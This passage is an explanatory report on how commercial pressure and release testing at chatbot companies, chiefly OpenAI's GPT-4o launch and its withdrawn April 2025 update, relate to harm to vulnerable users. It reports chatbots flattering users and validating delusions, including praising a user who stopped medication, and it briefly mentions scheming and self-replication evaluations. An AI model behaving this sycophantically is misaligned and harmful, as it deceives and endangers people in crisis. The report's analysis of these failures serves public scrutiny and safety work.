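# Commercial Release Pressure and Chatbot Harms to Vulnerable Users

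## How a chatbot is released, and where vulnerable users are exposed

A chatbot is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the companion characters of Character.AI run on large language models. These models learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and their makers then train them further to act as assistants or companions. People use them for homework and code, and also when they are lonely, ill or thinking about suicide. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) summarises US lawsuits against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI alleging that chatbots reinforced delusions, encouraged dependency or contributed to deaths. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent and has built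 layered protections for people at risk.

The question is whether commercial pressure on chatbot companies, together with weak internal release checks, has exposed vulnerable people to replies that encourage self-harm or reinforce delusions. The pressure and the harm need separate evidence because either can occur without the other.

### The terms

A vulnerable user is someone at higher risk of harm from a chatbot's replies because of age, mental illness, cognitive impairment, isolation or a current crisis. Anyone can have a crisis, so anyone can become vulnerable. In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states and territories wrote to thirteen AI companies (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). They named children, the elderly and people with mental illness as vulnerable, and said chatbots had also harmed people with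 no earlier vulnerability (Attorneys General, 2025).

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Anthropic describes it as telling users what they want to hear. Delusional reinforcement is a narrower term for replies that endorse, elaborate or protect a user's false fixed belief. In a delusional spiral, the user's delusional messages and the chatbot's validating replies strengthen each other over a long exchange.

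AI-associated delusions are delusions that arise or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) points out that reported cases mostly involve delusions and rarely hallucinations or disordered thought. It also stresses that nobody has established causation, because some of these people may have had a psychotic episode anyway, with the theme of the delusion coming from the chatbot.

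### From training to full release

Every update to a chatbot's model is a release, so a company releases the same chatbot many times. The stages described here are OpenAI's, as reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its post-mortem on an update it withdrew. Other companies may follow different steps.

Before release, developers train a base model on ideal answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety, user approval and fit with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave. The total reward is roughly a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, so the model's behavior depends heavily on the weights.

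Training can correct only the faults that some signal measures, and the result also depends on how the signals are weighted. In a hypothetical case with two signals, truth and approval, a reply that corrects the user scores 0.8 for truth and 0.4 for approval, while a reply that goes along with the user's mistake scores 0.4 and 0.9. If truth carries 80% of the weight, the correction wins by 0.72 to 0.50. At equal weights, the agreeable reply wins by 0.65 to 0.60, even though nobody intended to train the chatbot to flatter users. Au Yeung and colleagues cite research in which human raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, whether or not the answers were accurate.

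The developer next runs offline evaluations, which test the model on a fixed set of prompts before it reaches users. These tests are easy to repeat and good for comparing versions on anything the prompts cover, from mathematics to tone, but they miss whatever the test-writers left out. In spring 2025, OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. That October, it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests, as it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

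How well a chatbot does on a test for distress can depend on whether the signs appear together or are spread through the conversation. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers on a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks that included five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One version put all five signs in the last message, and the other put one in every fifth message. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the response that the support workers expected in 59% of conversations when the signs came together and in 3% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, fell from 97% to 87%. The researchers queried the models directly, without the extra protections of the finished products, so the figures do not describe ChatGPT or Claude as the public uses them. They are still relevant to offline evaluation, because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)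 shows that OpenAI also tests its models without those protections. OpenAI's tests for that model now include conversations in which no single message reveals the danger.

Chatbots can also fail later in a conversation or when a user argues with them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of harmful chatbot behaviour, collected 229 real conversations in which the first violation came after the opening turn. A test of opening messages alone would have missed all of these violations. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of simulated conversations with adolescents, failures to respect limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back. This held for more than 80% of the chatbots when they ran without a teen-aware system prompt. A test with a fixed script would not detect this increase unless the script included pushback.

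Experts inside the company also talk to each candidate model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". They can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. But a tester's feeling that something is off is hard to quantify, and the company has to weigh it against numerical test results. OpenAI launched the update discussed in the post-mortem despite such misgivings. A few sessions at work also can't reproduce weeks of nightly conversation with someone who has stopped sleeping.

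Some safety evaluations can block a launch. OpenAI said in May 2025 that these evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, but vulnerable users are usually not malicious. The company also tested whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it used its evaluations of problems such as deception more to track progress than to block a launch. It then promised to treat personality and other behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. Au Yeung and colleagues want every developer to go further by making psychological safety a condition of release and publishing the results.

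A test can block a release only if the company decides what score is too low. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though it scored lower on two new tests than the October version of its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports scores of 0.883 against 0.944 on mental health and 0.945 against 0.986 on emotional reliance, where 1 means no reply broke policy. The predecessor's August version had scored far lower, at 0.251 and 0.688. OpenAI described the declines from the October version as slight and said it would keep investigating.

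After the safety checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares their behaviour. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage patterns, which can include engagement metrics such as whether people return daily and how long their conversations last. Someone whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed may well press thumbs-up and come back the next day, which would count as a good result on these measures.

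Because serious failures are rare, a trial may also be too small to show whether a new version has made them more common. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, and a new version doubles the rate. In a trial of 20,000 conversations, the company should expect four failures instead of two. But an unchanged model would produce four or more in about one in seven such trials by chance. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5.1 document that its estimates of bad replies in sensitive conversations have "wide error bars" because such replies are so rare and A/B tests are so small.

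A full release gives the new version to every user, which produces enough data for monitoring to detect faults that were too rare to appear in the trial. However, monitoring can detect them only after users have received the faulty replies. A company that runs the model on its own servers can then withdraw it, and the Attorneys General asked for recall procedures with a record of success.

### Who can stop a launch

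OpenAI wrote "we decided" when explaining why it had launched the update it later withdrew, and did not name an official. The Attorneys General asked companies to make named executives responsible for product releases and sycophantic outputs, and to separate revenue from decisions about model safety.

OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, drawn from the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out commitments that let the committee halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that its concerns included effects on users' mental health, but would not say whether it had ever intervened. He later testified in the lawsuit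 *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for information had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and adds that it found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff. OpenAI has not published what it counts as a "safety and security" matter, so it is unclear whether a routine change to a chatbot's personality would ever reach the committee.

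### What protects a user during a conversation

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent a harmful reply or limit its effect. Some safeguards, such as training and testing, are applied before release. Several others act during the conversation, and most of these work only if an earlier step has detected the danger.

The first is the model's trained behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to refuse instructions for self-harm and to steer the person towards help, but this behaviour can weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. The company also said that if a user claimed to be invincible after two nights without sleep, ChatGPT might treat this as play and go along with it.

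A new chat has the opposite problem, because the earlier warning signs may be missing. OpenAI addresses this with "safety summaries", short, temporary notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the work as covering suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so delusions that involve none of these fall outside it.

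Classifiers are separate models that score messages for a category such as self-harm, and OpenAI uses them to block replies that break its rules. They fail when they score a dangerous message too low. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous messages but also flags more harmless ones. If a classifier correctly labels 99% of dangerous conversations and 99% of harmless ones, and 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, it flags 99 of the 100 along with 9,999 harmless ones. About 1% of the flagged conversations are then dangerous. OpenAI compares this problem to screening for a rare disease.

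*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes OpenAI's plan to route conversations that show signs of acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model, which followed safety rules more consistently in OpenAI's tests. The system may never detect acute distress in a user whose delusion builds up cheerfully over a month, and that user would stay with the original model.

Crisis referral means giving the user a helpline or another way to reach human help. For example, Anthropic may show a banner in Claude with helplines and a digital safety plan. The user still has to act on it, and someone who believes he has made a great discovery has no obvious reason to call a crisis line.

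Human review comes last and covers only what automated systems flag. OpenAI uses human reviewers because these systems can miss intent or nuance, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). When there is a risk of self-harm, OpenAI can alert the parents of a teenager with a linked account and, since May 2026, an adult nominated by an adult user. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that after software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, trained staff review the case, and the contact gets a brief message without the transcript. This process fails if the user never nominated anyone, the contact declined, the software missed the signs or the staff misjudged them. OpenAI aims to finish its review within an hour, which may be too long.

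### From commercial pressure to harm

The cases in the following sections test one causal chain, in which commercial pressure leads a company to skip or overrule a check. The company then releases a model whose behaviour has changed, or one with a fault that the check would have caught. Vulnerable users encounter that behaviour, and some of them are harmed.

Evidence that a company wanted to beat a rival does not prove that this motive decided the launch. Sometimes a test is missing because nobody thought of it, which is a weakness in the company's checks but not a commercial choice. A skipped test contributes to harm only if it would have found the fault and somebody would have acted on the result. Linking the launch to a user's harm also requires knowing which version of the model the user was talking to and whether its replies made the outcome more likely. The effect of the replies is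 the hardest part to prove, because people in crisis usually have other troubles and no one can observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The list below ranks kinds of evidence by how well they support claims about a company's decisions. Chat logs would rank first for claims about what a chatbot told a user.

1. Company admissions carry the most weight when they go against the company's interest. OpenAI's statement that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations proves that the company knew of the fault by August 2025. Its figures for its own improvement are a different matter, since the company chose the test and did the scoring.
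2. Internal documents can fix what staff knew, and when, before anyone had a lawsuit to prepare for. They tend to come out in pieces, selected by a leaker or a litigant, and a warning in a memo does not prove that the person who approved the launch had read it.
3. Reporting based on employees can reveal pressure and arguments that never reached paper. Outsiders often cannot check an anonymous account, so agreement between several people who were in a position to know counts for much more than one vivid quotation.
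4. Chat logs, if complete, prove what the user and the chatbot wrote and in what order. They cannot settle what the user would have done otherwise. Nor do they give a rate of harm: dramatic cases reach journalists and doctors more easily, and, as Au Yeung and colleagues observe, there is no matching count of heavy users who came to no harm.
5. Experiments can isolate a cause of the model's behaviour, as Peart and colleagues did by changing only how the signs of distress arrived. Most use scripted or simulated users, so they tell us little about what happened to a particular person, and nothing about why a company released the model.
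6. Complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, contain allegations and not findings, and need the company's answer beside them. A complaint may quote an internal email or a chat log; that material then deserves the weight of an email or a log, with the caution that the plaintiff's lawyers picked the passage.

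## The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The model handled text, images and speech, and came to power ChatGPT. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Matthew and Maria Raine trace the death of their 16-year-old son Adam to that launch. He died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI cut its safety testing short to beat Google. Their lawyers say they will prove that the company rushed the product out for money, according to Arshad's *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (2025). OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

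There is good evidence that OpenAI rushed the launch of GPT-4o, but much weaker evidence linking the rush to Adam Raine's death. The hurried tests were for other dangers, and OpenAI had changed the model several times before he died.

### The launch date

The main events of 2024 ran as follows:

- **Early March:** OpenAI gave the first outside testers access to early versions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's public safety report on the model.
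- **April:** A member of the team that tests for catastrophic risks told executives that time would be tight.
- **8 May:** OpenAI published its first Model Spec, which also changed the rules for conversations about self-harm.
- **13 May:** GPT-4o launched, at first with text output only.
- **14 May:** Google's conference opened. OpenAI announced that Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and former chief scientist, was leaving.
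- **Days later:** Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned and criticised the company in public.
- **Late June:** The outside testing described in the system card ended.
- **8 August:** OpenAI published the system card.

People inside OpenAI told Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), for *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, that the company chose GPT-4o's launch date largely because of Google's conference. They said OpenAI knew that Google would show new AI features on 14 May and wanted to draw attention away from them. OpenAI replied that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

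The Raines go further, alleging in their complaint that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o "later that year" and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch forward when he learned of Google's date. Kahn and colleagues reported no such plan. The difference matters because a company can choose a date to spoil a rival's event and still leave enough time for testing, but moving a date forward usually leaves someone with less time to do their work. For now, the claim that OpenAI moved the launch rests on the complaint.

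### One week, or nine days

The Washington Post first reported the shortened tests in July 2024, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing procedure to meet the May date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before that testing began. One of the three said the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and added, "We basically failed at the process." The Raines' complaint repeats this remark from the article.

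OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the launch had been stressful for staff but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said it would allow more time in future. A representative of the preparedness team, which runs the tests for catastrophic risk, confirmed to the paper that the evaluations took a single week. He said that was enough time to complete them but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". His team had rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators waiting in several cities. In April he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

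A source later gave Kahn and colleagues a harsher account, saying the safety teams had nine days for testing and worked more than 20 hours a day. According to this source, OpenAI had not fully finished or verified the testing at launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. The difference between seven days and nine hardly matters, and may only reflect what each source was counting. More importantly, the company's own representative confirmed that the testing was compressed, and the remaining dispute is over whether a week was enough.

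The accounts also differ over who refused the extra time. The complaint alleges that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted longer. Kahn and colleagues' source said staff had pleaded with Murati, who had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she told them the date could not change. Both could be true if Murati was passing on Altman's decision, but nobody has published evidence of that. The complaint also cites "reports" that OpenAI squeezed months of planned evaluation into a week. The Post reported the week of testing and the complaints from employees, but not a plan for months of testing.

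### The resignations

Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to keep control of future AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised this work a fifth of its computing power but never delivered it, according to sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities) remained.

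The complaint alleges that the rushed launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of safety researchers, but the order of events fits this claim poorly. Sutskever had been absent from the company since November 2023, when he voted to remove Altman and the company reinstated Altman. William Saunders, an engineer quoted in the complaint as describing "rushed and not very solid" safety work, had resigned in February, three months before the launch. The shortage of computing power that Leike complained about must have begun well before May. The resignations are better evidence of a long dispute over priorities, of which GPT-4o was one part. They also provide little evidence about harm to vulnerable users, because the people who left had mostly worried about systems far more powerful than a chatbot that flatters someone in distress.

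### What the week of tests covered

The tests at the centre of the dispute had the same focus. They belonged to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a written procedure for catastrophic risks, which the company defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. The framework had four categories:

- **Cybersecurity.** Testers gave GPT-4o 172 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. It solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level.
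- **Biological and other weapons.** The system card describes a trial in which experts and novices answered questions relevant to making a biological threat, some with the internet and some with GPT-4o.
- **Autonomy.** Testers asked the model to carry out tasks it would need in order to copy itself and acquire resources. It failed in all 100 trials.
- **Persuasion.** Researchers compared the effect of GPT-4o's articles and chatbots on political opinions with that of articles by professional writers. The AI did better in three cases out of twelve, which put its text marginally into "medium" risk.

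OpenAI could not release a model that scored "high" in any category until it had reduced the risk to medium. None of the categories covered emotional reliance, sycophancy or delusional reinforcement, so no result on those subjects could have blocked a release under this rule.

Persuasion is the risk category closest to encouraging delusions, and OpenAI's result there is in dispute. According to Kahn and colleagues, a safety researcher told others at the company after the launch that GPT-4o might really be a "high" risk for persuasion. If so, the framework should have blocked its release. OpenAI said the later, higher scores came from a flaw in the method. Even a sound persuasion score would be a poor guide to the risk of delusions, because the test measures whether a model can move people towards a view they did not hold. In a delusional spiral, the user supplies much of the belief and the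 model only has to go along with it.

The preparedness tests were only part of the testing. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on GPT-4o between March and June. Some were psychologists, and the topics included self-harm and the risk that users would treat the model as a person. From the second of four phases onwards, the red teamers had multi-turn conversations with the model. Some of this work came after the text launch, as did the two independent assessments in the system card. Those assessments, by the research groups METR and Apollo Research, covered autonomous action and scheming, meaning an AI gaming the people who oversee it.

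### Whether more weeks would have helped

OpenAI would have learned more about hacking and pathogens by running the same tests for more weeks, but more weeks of ordinary use by testers would probably not have revealed anything about attachment. If one heavy user in 1,000 fell into a delusional spiral within a month, a group of 65 testers, the number in each of the last two phases, would have had about a 6% chance of producing even one case in that month. The true chance was probably lower, since professional testers are unlike the users most at risk.

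A purpose-built test could have worked much faster. The best example is in the complaint, which cites OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. There, GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm category when testers sent single prompts and 73.5% when they used conversations of several turns. The Raines infer from this that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely" with isolated prompts. That is too strong a claim about all the testing, because red teamers held longer conversations, but it may well be true of the scored tests. According to Times of AI's paraphrase, OpenAI responded that GPT-4o went through extensive evaluations related to mental health before launch.

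The tests may also have used different prompts, so the two scores do not prove that length alone caused the drop. But they show that OpenAI could measure the weakness once it ran a suitable test, and such a test need not take months. A longer schedule would have helped only if somebody had used the time to write one. That is doubtful, because a year later OpenAI still had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The rush may have mattered indirectly, since people working 20-hour days have little time to ask what they have forgotten to measure. But the gap in testing lasted too long after the rush for the rush to be its main cause.

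### What OpenAI had noticed about emotional reliance

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, users in early testing spoke to the model in ways that suggested they were forming a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that these cases appeared benign but called for further study of how such effects develop over time. It added that more varied groups of users, with more varied needs, would help define the risk.

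The GPT-4o System Card warns that users might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It also warns that the model's ability to remember details about a user makes the product more compelling and creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence". The Raines allege in their complaint that the same memory feature helped keep Adam engaged.

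But the card puts all this under "societal impacts", next to scientific research and medical knowledge. OpenAI describes a safeguard and gives results for the risk of the model imitating a user's voice, but for emotional reliance it gives no score, threshold or safeguard of its own and promises only more research. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study of the subject, appeared the following spring, after the model had been in public use for almost a year.

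This admission against OpenAI's interest proves that the company knew of the risk by 8 August 2024, but not quite that it knew on launch day, because testing ran until late June and the system card does not date the remarks. The card also does not mention users with delusions. The closest it comes is reporting that red teamers could get the model to produce conspiracy theories, which they feared would be more convincing when spoken aloud.

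### Which GPT-4o

The name GPT-4o covers a series of models. OpenAI said in its post-mortem on the update it withdrew in 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the launch. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. The withdrawn update, which made the model far more flattering, came on 25 April, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Raine therefore never used that update, and by his last months he was no longer using the version OpenAI had tested in May 2024.

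This leaves a gap in the argument that a rushed test led to Adam's death. The Raines would have to show that the fault already existed in May 2024, that a proper test would have found it, that OpenAI would then have fixed it, and that later updates would not have undone the fix. OpenAI can contest every step. It also disputes that the chatbot's replies caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it.

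The plaintiffs can answer that an update normally builds on the previous version, so a weakness can pass from one to the next. OpenAI also said it had learned "over time" that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which suggests a lasting fault. The most direct evidence would come from running the May 2024 version, if OpenAI has kept it, through the later multi-turn tests. A low score would show that the weakness existed at launch and that testing could have found it.

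They could also argue that the versions shared a training method. Notes by ziyunli quote a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, as reporting that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. If that method shaped the model from the beginning, a tendency to please users was part of the design, and the updates only made it stronger or weaker. The quoted passages mention "prerelease versions" trained heavily on these signals but do not date them, so it is unclear whether the May 2024 model was one of them.

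The Raines' best answer is probably to rely less on the launch. Their complaint's main legal claims are defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and they can direct all three at the product Adam actually used. OpenAI had eleven months between the launch and his death to test long conversations, and it chose to release each update during that time. The hurried week in May would then be evidence of the company's habits and priorities, and would not need to have caused anything that happened in 2025.

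### Later evidence on testing and internal review

OpenAI had promised to allow more time. Four months after GPT-4o, it released o1, a reasoning model, and Kahn and colleagues heard a similar account of that launch. A source said that many teams thought o1 was not ready and that Altman overruled them, largely because he wanted to impress investors during a funding round. OpenAI normally finishes refining a model's helpfulness and safety before launch, but this work continued after o1's release. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sit on the board's safety committee, replied that the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations" and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely.

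Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity into a profit-making business reached trial in spring 2026 and produced sworn evidence. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. In a video deposition played on 6 May, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared one model to skip this board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The Verge's report, which Techyes copied, adds that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. She also called her criticism of Altman "completely management related".

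The model in question was not GPT-4o. Tasha McCauley, a former board member, gave similar testimony about Altman's statements and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to a report reposted by SarkariForms. McCauley left the board in November 2023, so if she learned of the episode as a director, it happened at least half a year before the GPT-4o launch. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. The lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, about such a release, and Schizer said that no board should accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The Piedmont Exedra's account of the hearing shows that the question was hypothetical, so Schizer's answer is not evidence that Altman skipped a review.

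Murati's testimony is a sworn account from a senior insider, but no court has confirmed or rejected it. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* records the judge telling the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). If Murati is right, whether a model bypassed the safety board could depend on what one executive told another, and the error emerged only because she looked into it herself. It is not publicly known whether GPT-4o went before that board. The system card names a different body, the Safety Advisory Group, which recommended the model's risk ratings. The preparedness representative had warned that group that it would have little time to study the results.

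OpenAI does sometimes hold a model back, as in August 2026, when it delayed one called Astra because hackers might use it to outpace defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That risk falls under cybersecurity, one of the four categories that could already have stopped GPT-4o's release in 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI fired several safety researchers for an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, a claim the company disputed in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. Twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

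## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised and agreed with users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published its account of the decision to launch, and employees later gave theirs to the New York Times. Both accounts describe a choice between good usage figures and a warning from the company's staff. They contain much less information about harm, because the update was in general use for less than four days.

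### The launch and the rollback

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They trace OpenAI's interest in usage to early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told them this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about whether a system was impressive. By April 2025, the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure, and Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o.

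OpenAI had an early warning in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails put this new behaviour "on our radar". But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

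For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the replies from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. A member of the team told the Times that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in extravagant language.

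OpenAI launched HH anyway, beginning the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completing it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In a more worrying case cited by Georgetown Law, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Some people were plainly testing the chatbot, so such posts are better evidence of how it would respond than of who was hurt by it.

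Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Altman announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users, Fortune reported.

The version that OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It adjusted GG's system prompt, but GPT-4o remained the default model until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and HH, the withdrawn version, was not available for long enough to explain most of them.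 If sycophancy contributed to these crises, the versions that OpenAI did not withdraw probably contributed more than HH did.

### How users' approval became a reward

The update included fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

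Nobody has rated a new reply yet, so the developer needs a way to predict its rating. Lambert (2025) infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to do this. Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies in which a person preferred one to the other, but this one would have learned from ratings of individual replies, which is feasible.

With two signals, a simple formula gives the weight at which flattery starts to win. Let p be a reply's score on the primary signal, t its predicted approval and w the weight on approval:

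R = (1 − w)p + wt

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid reply might score p = 0.7 and t = 0.5, and a flattering reply might score p = 0.6 and t = 0.8 (these numbers are invented).

| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| w = 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once w, the weight on approval, exceeds 0.25. In general, the threshold is Δp/(Δp + Δt), where Δp is the candid reply's lead on the primary signal and Δt is the flattering reply's lead on approval.

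This threshold is lower for users who badly want to hear a particular answer. Someone convinced that he has discovered a new law of physics might give a candid reply 0.1 for approval and a flattering one 0.9. If the primary scores stay the same, the threshold for him is w = 0.11. A model trained with w = 0.2 would learn to be candid about the business plan but to flatter the man with the physics theory. A developer could prevent this with a primary signal that penalises flattery more heavily when the user seems deluded, but would first have to recognise those conversations.

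The threshold also helps explain how changes that looked beneficial separately could cause trouble together, as OpenAI thinks they did. If two changes each raise the effective weight on approval from 0.15 to 0.22, engineers who test them separately won't see the flattering response score higher in the business-plan example. Together, the changes raise the weight to 0.29, which is enough for the flattering response to score higher. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, but not for sycophancy.

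Raters prefer answers that match their beliefs, and this preference carries over to models trained on their choices. In a 2023 Anthropic study cited by Georgetown Law, such models often favoured a convincing sycophantic answer over an accurate one. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings have a further weakness, because users are rating replies to their own prompts and, unlike independent raters, may have a stake in the ideas being judged. Lambert quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply.

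Memory can add to sycophancy after training. ChatGPT can draw on stored facts about a user and on earlier conversations, so if someone has spent a week describing himself as a prophet, the model may already have that information when he starts the next chat. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. An average could easily hide the effect, since most users' stored memories contain nothing dangerous to agree with. Lambert points out that testing would require invented users with realistic histories, and that no set of them could cover everybody. The issue has become more important since OpenAI extended personalisation based on past chats in May and June 2026, first to paying users and then to free ones, according to its *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026).

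### What the A/B test could detect

OpenAI's A/B tests of HH "seemed to indicate" that users liked it. Even if the company had counted mental health crises, a trial of ordinary size would probably have been too small to detect an increase.

An illustrative calculation shows why. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If that were the base rate, each arm of the trial had 50,000 users, and the new version raised the rate by a fifth, the company should expect 35 cases among users of the old version and 42 among users of the new one. Chance alone makes the difference between two such counts vary by about √(35 + 42), or roughly 9, so a gap of 7 would be little evidence of a real increase. At the usual 5% significance level, the company would detect the increase in only about one trial in eight.

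To detect it in four trials out of five, which statisticians call 80% power, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)²

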